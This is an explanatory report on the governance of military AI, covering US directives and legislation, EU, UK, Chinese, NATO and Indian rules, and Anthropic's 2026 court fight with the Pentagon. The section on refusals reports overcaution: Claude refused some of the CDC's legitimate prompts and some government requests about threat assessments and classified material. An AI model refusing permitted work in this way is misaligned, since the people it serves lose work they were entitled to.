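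Another is a 2021 memo containing six tenets for responsible AI. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked officials on ten military AI projects how they applied the tenets, and published the results on 14 October 2026. Officials on four projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said officials could treat the tenets loosely because "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

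The GAO's findings also matter for weapons, because the directive requires the AI in a weapon to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and senior reviewers have to check this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

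### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the rules were keeping pace with spending. She said that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to a requested $55 billion in fiscal 2027. The request is more than 240 times the 2026 budget. She also said that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected.

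Michael said the policy "absolutely needs updating," according to The Cipher Brief, citing changing threats and lessons from Iran. The United States wanted machines that could hunt by themselves for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He expected the level of risk to vary by use, and thought the policy would have to change more often than in the past.

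President Trump ordered an update on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version and told him to review it every year. The memorandum asks agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also calls for rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. It doesn't contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it's unclear from the order alone whether the new version will keep it.

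News searches found no revised directive as of 2 December 2026. One could exist without being public, since the department revised its targeting doctrine in April and the change became known only when Bloomberg obtained the document. But the 2023 directive was cleared for public release, and a replacement would attract attention.

Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with the forces that the directive would govern. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new drone command. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

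### The 2024 memorandum is no longer in force

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. It was published with a framework that listed AI uses national security agencies were not allowed to pursue. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" the earlier one "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, so the list has had no force as presidential policy since that date. Any listed use that breaks another law is still illegal.

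The new memorandum also prohibits agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, described the memorandum's promises to respect constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argued that the priority had shifted from governance to speed of adoption.

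Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, so some of the rules that replace the 2024 list may be secret. Agencies had 120 days to change how they buy AI so that their staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. These rules matter more now that the Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, because a contract on those terms adds no prohibitions beyond those the government has already accepted.

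### What Congress has enacted and what it has proposed

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 is law, and it affects foundation models partly by ordering reforms to how the Pentagon buys commercial products, which include general-purpose models. Easier purchasing can bring a model to the armed forces sooner, but it doesn't determine what an officer may do with it. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers were worried the Pentagon was not using the flexible powers they had already given it.

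The House passed its bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026, by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk, the bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to daily operation. This is much broader than the directive. An error in a Maven target list or a fault in the Pentagon's chatbot portal could count as an incident, even if no autonomous weapon was involved.

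The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill in June, by 18 votes to 9. Its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force"
- require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- make the department keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
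- write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also forbid the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track people in the United States for constitutionally protected activity. According to NOTUS, it would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without incorporating appropriate human judgement, a provision that could matter more for foundation models. This would extend the directive's central phrase to planning software, the first row of the table. The bill lists the controls a system must have, but doesn't specify how much time or information an officer needs to exercise that judgement.

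Accounts differ on the provision's origin. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, attribute it to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and says it also includes substantial parts of a bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly still voted against the full defence bill because of its cost and the war in Iran.

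As a statute, Kelly's amendment would outrank Trump's order, which is a presidential memorandum, so the department could not remove by revision a duty that Congress had enacted. But O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go too far when they write that the amendment would effectively override the order by blocking the removal of humans from decisions to kill. The same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the review it would enact is a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator.

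Neither bill had become law by 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add safeguards to the fiscal 2027 act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate did not begin its debate in July because a vote to proceed failed on the 14th, by 50 to 46. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before the president could sign it. The Pentagon still treated legislation for the drone command as uncertain in its memo of 30 November, which suggests that the act was unfinished then too.

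### Directives or statute?

Directives are easier to correct than laws. If Congress wrote a poor definition into law, fixing it might take years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology is out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said his team wrote it to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have reason to want them, because a drone that hits the wrong target is little use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks updating the directive's definitions would be enough.

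The best argument on the other side is that the 2024 memorandum lasted less than twenty months and was ended by a single sentence. The defense secretary can likewise replace Directive 3000.09 without a vote, and the department that wants the weapons decides which ones are exempt from review. Horowitz himself thought Congress could make a difference by legislating the human role in decisions to use force.

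A statute would still be ambiguous if Congress enacted "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining the phrase. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check the weapons, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Legislation can also stall for unrelated reasons. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of Iran and the bill's total spending, but they did not object to its AI rules.

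The requirements to hold a review, report incidents and waivers to Congress, and keep records are better suited to a statute than test methods are. They don't depend on how a particular model works, and a department in a hurry has the most reason to drop them. Test methods do depend on the technology, so the department should be free to change them. Reporting would also show whether any weapon has gone through the senior review, which has been an open question since at least 2019.

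### Which distinctions do these rules depend on?

American rules on military AI bind the armed forces, which know that their own use is military, so the rules rarely require anyone to tell military from civilian use. They depend mostly on distinctions between military uses, in particular whether the software is part of a weapon and whether an operator selects the target. An engineer with access to the system can answer both questions by looking at what the model is connected to and what happens after it makes a recommendation.

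Applying the rules also requires knowing which version of a model is running. A changed algorithm needs a new senior review if it differs "substantially" from the approved one, but the directive doesn't define a threshold. This standard is hard to apply to a language model because fine-tuning can slightly alter billions of weights, and only testing will show whether the model now ranks targets differently. If suppliers deliver new models more often, as Trump's memorandum calls for, someone will have to make this judgement more often.

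Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule concerns the tools programmers use, but reviewers would need a similar record for the model inside a weapon or targeting system to know whether it is still the one they approved.

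## How do other countries and alliances regulate military use?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is detailed and binding, but it excludes military use. It regulates AI systems according to the risk of each use and places separate duties on companies that sell general-purpose models. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but kept the military exclusion in Article 2(3).

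### The European Union's exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts an AI system from the EU AI Act to the extent that people sell, deploy or use it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a contractor, and whether or not anyone has modified the system, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*. The Act also does not cover systems that nobody sells or deploys in the EU, if people in the EU use the output only for these purposes. A Polish intelligence officer could therefore read a report from a system running in Virginia without bringing that system under the Act.

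The word "exclusively" is hard to apply when a product has both civilian and military customers. EU legislators addressed this in recital 24, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act but isn't binding by itself. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, they justified the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. A company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces' use of that system stays outside it. The same applies when the armed forces use a system sold only for civilian purposes, according to the recital's closing sentences, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces. Anyone who uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, must make it comply with the Act.

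### One model, a hospital and a defence ministry

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital and a defence ministry in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model. It must give this documentation to the authorities on request, as Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company must also test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

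These duties apply to the model, so the sale to the ministry doesn't remove them. The wording of Article 2 supports this reading, because its exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", while its military exclusion mentions only systems. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company builds for one army and sells to nobody else, because Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security.

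The hospital's duties depend on what it does with the model. If it uses a system built on the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the Act classes the system as high-risk. The system's maker must manage risks and keep technical records, and the hospital must assign trained people to oversee it. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

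The ministry has no duties under the Act if it uses the model only to summarise intelligence or rank targets. It also doesn't have to tell the company about a serious error, so the company may be unable to report the most important incidents.

Next, the ministry fine-tunes its copy on classified reports. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so this use remains outside the Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a civilian customer who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. If the company used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the customer would have to use more than about 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The company's documents still describe the model it sold, and nobody outside the ministry has to describe the altered copy.

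If the ministry later lends that copy to the hospital during an epidemic, the hospital's use falls under the Act. But the hospital would struggle to show that the system complies, because the fine-tuning data are secret.

All of this assumes that someone can tell military uses from civilian ones. A regulator would have to take the ministry's word, because the Act gives it no power to inspect the systems. Some uses are unclear even to the user. French gendarmes, for example, have military status but do police work, and a defence ministry that screens job applicants with AI is doing something the Act treats as high-risk for other employers.

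Courts might read the exclusion narrowly. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou cites EU case law that distinguishes a government's own actions from obligations it places on private companies. The EU's Court of Justice can review such obligations even when their aim is national security. This would matter if a government ordered a company to hand over data or run a model. An ordinary purchase imposes no such obligation, so the case law probably gives little help against the ministry in this example.

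The Act can still affect armies indirectly. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) calls the boundaries of such exclusions "porous" and warns that civil regulation can shape the market armed forces buy from. If a company withdraws a model from Europe or changes it to comply with the Act, European defense ministries also lose the model or get the changed version.

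### European money and the Council of Europe

The EU attaches conditions to the military research it funds. The European Defence Fund, which has about €7.3 billion for 2021–2027, may not finance lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over the selection of targets and attacks on people. It can still fund defensive countermeasures and early warning systems. Applicants also go through an ethics review.

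This condition is binding, but a member state that develops the same weapon with its own money doesn't have to meet it. The condition also applies only to weapons that attack people, so a language model that recommends targets to an officer would normally fall outside it.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether, following the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. In the example of the shared model, the convention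 would cover a public hospital but not the defence ministry.

### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

British policy covers much of what the EU leaves out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for ministry staff. It applies to weapons, language models used in human resources, and software that proposes courses of action or plans logistics. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover such planning software. JSP 936 excludes search engines, as well as office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk.

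The directive has no list of forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, and that designers could make most ideas acceptable with enough human control.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper oversight. Each part's executive board must send the ministry's second most senior civil servant, the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Project teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of possible harm, and the rating determines who must approve that use.

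| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry running the project |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or exceptionally ministers |

Teams base the level of approval on the risk that remains once safeguards are working as intended, so the rating depends on how much they trust the safeguards. If a team counts an officer's approval of each target as an effective check, it may give a targeting tool a lower risk rating and need a less senior official to sign off, even if the officer has only seconds to review each target. The directive partly guards against this by singling out AI used in physical attacks for "special attention".

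Outsiders can't see how teams arrive at the ratings because the method is in the second part of JSP 936. That part was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory.

The documentation rules are more specific than the ethical principles. Staff must record a model's assumptions, known errors and intended operating conditions, and label documents and images made with AI. After an update, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because further training can make a model worse at something it used to do well. If a system behaves outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

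JSP 936 requires the ministry to have the same confidence in models it buys as in those it builds. A supplier that relies on third-party software, including open-source software, must explain why this doesn't undermine the result. For foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if British staff will train it further. The ministry must also document the origin of all training and test data. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because it is realistic for a program trained on labelled pictures of tanks but hardly for a foundation model. Teams may depart from requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the added risk, and a team buying a commercial foundation model would probably need this exception.

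Britain's dependence on American suppliers makes the missing evidence harder to get. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says British evaluators' access to American models depends on trust and goodwill, and calls for mandatory testing. The Ministry of Defence can refuse to buy a model it can't examine, but it would then give up some of the most capable ones.

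### How well does JSP 936 work?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers by October 2025, and that over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. Some organisations also needed more consistent contract terms, which matters because a contract is the main way to make a supplier hand over evidence.

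In the report, the ministry judges that its own oversight matches the level of AI activity, but it gives no figures for how many systems fall into each risk class or how many projects have been stopped. Its admissions about staff and contracts are more credible, since it had little reason to exaggerate them. When the ministry issued JSP 936, it warned that the document was an "aiming point" and that many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Its Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for people who build and supply these systems, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

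Meanwhile, the UK is buying military AI faster. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme to find and strike targets faster (Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, 2026). Later that year the government created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work first on intelligence analysis and military planning. In *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it promises "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" but also responsible deployment. If those exemptions cover the approvals in JSP 936, they would weaken that policy in the areas where armed forces have most use for foundation models.

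### What is public about China?

China has published its diplomatic positions on military AI, but little about the rules inside its armed forces. In a December 2021 position paper, it urged states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. It also called for human control over weapon systems and compliance with international humanitarian law. A second paper, in November 2022, covered AI ethics more generally. Both papers are diplomatic statements, and Chinese officers can't be disciplined for violating them.

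The civilian rules are binding but don't cover most military use. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company must therefore follow the measures for its public chatbot, but an army unit that runs the same model on its own network doesn't have to. The EU's duties for general-purpose models instead apply to models placed on the market.

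Chinese law leaves military rules to the Central Military Commission, the body headed by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, assigns it the protection of military data. The commission can issue binding regulations without publishing them, so the lack of a public Chinese equivalent to JSP 936 is only weak evidence that no such rules exist. Outsiders can learn from procurement notices what units want to buy, but not what review a system must pass before an officer uses it.

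### NATO and India

NATO members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes the ability to switch a system off
- bias mitigation

NATO's principles apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover decision support as well as weapons. They are political commitments, and each government decides how to carry them out. The British Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's.

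In October 2022 NATO allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practice. The board was supposed to produce a certification standard by the end of 2023, but the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development in November 2024. NATO didn't wait for the standard before buying AI, and announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of Maven for its operational command, with language models among the intended tools.

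Allies that share a model may use it differently even if they agree on principles. JSP 936 warns that partners may use British AI in ways that conflict with British policy. It recommends that the senior officer check for this as far as possible before sharing a system, but the corresponding check on foreign AI that British forces will use is compulsory.

India published a framework for its own forces, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, in October 2024. It provides criteria for judging whether a system is reliable, safe, transparent, fair and protective of privacy. Unlike JSP 936, it doesn't make human control one of its main principles. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, India questioned whether a proposed standard of human control and judgement would apply at every stage from design to use. The framework is guidance, and Indian forces have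 published little about how they apply it.

### Legal force, coverage and reporting

The international texts and EU laws with the most legal force mostly exclude military decision support. The documents that do cover it are internal policies, guidance or political promises.

| Rules | Legal force | Decision support | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Excluded if use is exclusively military | None required on military use |
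| European Defence Fund | Binding condition of funding | Outside the condition on autonomous weapons | Funded projects, but not later military use |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Excluded for national defence | None required on defence |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding on ministry staff, not a statute | Covered | Summary in 2025, no figures on individual systems |
| China | Binding civilian rules, military rules largely unpublished | Unknown for the armed forces | Position papers |
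| NATO principles | Political commitment | Covered | No duty on allies to report publicly |
| India's framework | Guidance | Covered in general terms | Little on how forces apply it |

British reporting is the most extensive, but it has gaps even for office work. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request showed in November 2026 that the ministry has no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This doesn't necessarily break JSP 936, which requires staff to label AI-assisted products within its scope but not to list them all in one place. Without such a list, though, the ministry would struggle to tell Parliament how often its officials rely on a model, or to find every document affected by a model's fault.

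## Can a developer limit what the military does with its model?

A developer can try to limit military use of its model by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or controlling access to it. All three are less reliable when the model runs on a classified network, where the developer can't see what users ask. In 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon over two such limits in two federal courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

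### Contract terms, refusals and access

A contract can restrict what customers do with a model's answers as well as what they ask. AI companies commonly have a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. Anthropic's policy has an addendum for military and intelligence users, according to a summary of the dispute on Mondaq. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that by January 2026 the addendum allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Suggesting targets to an officer violates neither prohibition, so Claude's reported use in Iran was probably within the policy.

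A usage policy is only a promise, though. If a military unit breaks it, the company can complain, sue or stop supplying the model, but it has to find out first.

Trained refusals work even when the developer isn't monitoring use, because the behaviour is in the weights. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests it should decline, until a refusal becomes the most probable reply to similar requests. But the model can respond only to the text it receives. A request to rank ten radar sites by importance can look the same whether an officer will study the answer or software will pass it straight to a drone. A request to summarise one person's messages doesn't show whether a program is sending the same request about a million other people. Refusals are therefore better suited to blocking forbidden content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, than to preventing use for forbidden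 purposes.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. PJ Media reports that Claude also refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

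A developer has the most control over access when it runs the model on its own servers, where it can vet customers, look for misuse and suspend accounts. It loses most of this control when it gives a copy to a defence contractor or a classified cloud service, and all of it when it publishes the weights. It can still decline to supply the next version.

### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

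Claude Gov is a group of models that Anthropic tailored to national security users. The Pentagon has had access to them since March 2025, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Judge Lin's order compares their safeguards with those of the commercial product.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, including the two limits |
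| Training | For general customers | For national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations.

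These facts come mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the case. But the government offered no evidence against them. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk that the company would tamper with future versions.

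Anthropic therefore had no direct way to check whether the military was respecting its two limits. Judge Lin called the limits purely contractual and found that the company could not enforce them by technical means. Asking its partners was one of the few ways to find out, but Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The evidence before the court doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later assured the department that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

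### From "all lawful uses" to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. Anthropic already had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and a Top Secret facility clearance that had taken 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

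Amodei gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Claude might also collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

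On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Anthropic's products are dangerous, while using the Act implies that they are essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

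At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even for civilian work. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this wider ban.

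The department completed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days.

### What did the other suppliers accept?

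Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was talking about a rival, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but the layer's value does depend on who controls it. OpenAI has more control over military use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov if it can see and block requests, but little more than a promise if the department can switch the layer off.

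The January strategy presumably put the "any lawful use" provision into later contracts for OpenAI's and xAI's models. The department added Google's Gemini to GenAI.mil before the strategy, but it was already demanding the same terms from Anthropic for that portal. Hegseth's remark is weak evidence of what Google or xAI signed, because he was pressing Anthropic to give in. A supplier could also accept all lawful uses but keep some control through conditions on hosting or updates.

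An "any lawful use" clause still requires the Pentagon to obey the law, but the uses it permits can change without a change to the contract. If the department loosened Directive 3000.09, its order on autonomous weapons, it could do more with every model it had bought on these terms. Anthropic's prohibition would stay the same until both sides agreed to change it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Techdirt quotes the broader definition, from § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

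| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

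Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. She also found serious procedural faults. Hegseth had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters didn't discuss any. Department regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

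Judge Lin also ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process, but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She noted that nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

Reports conflict on who wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision. PJ Media quotes a Bloomberg Law passage that credits the majority opinion to Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, but PJ Media itself says she dissented. MeriTalk reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also names Katsas as the author.

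Katsas read "manipulate" to include openly training Claude not to perform certain tasks, as Anthropic had done. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on his reading, the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's motive. Katsas cited requests that Claude had refused and the disagreement over the overseas operation. He wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, the department had reason to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

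Henderson thought this reading of "manipulate" was too broad. She read it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggest deliberate subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The judges also differed on the technical facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't interfere with a model once it is running, and the government had dropped its claim to the contrary by the time the appeals court ruled. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that the company trains the models and could supply changed versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a company that can't interfere with a deployed model can still build refusals into the next one. But the department chooses when to install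 a new version and can test it first, which makes the risk easier to manage than the majority's reasoning implies.

On the constitutional question, Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that they had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. In April, the same three appeals judges had declined to suspend the designation in an order that already named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

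There is evidence for both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and explicitly tied it to the contract term. That supports Katsas's account, although newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. Lin's account better explains the ban's scope and tone. If the contract term had been the only problem, the department could have stopped buying Claude. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor and accused it of "arrogance". Michael's risk memo listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

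The courts also differed on due process. Lin saw no urgency that could justify the department acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied because the department notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

### Where the case stood in November 2026

The department needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, so Anthropic's victory in California didn't restore its military business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government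 opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

The California judgment included a permanent injunction. The government's appeal against the earlier preliminary injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California after that ruling.

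Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses. He also claimed that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial policy.

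### Who should decide?

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If every supplier set its own limits, officers using a system with several models would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

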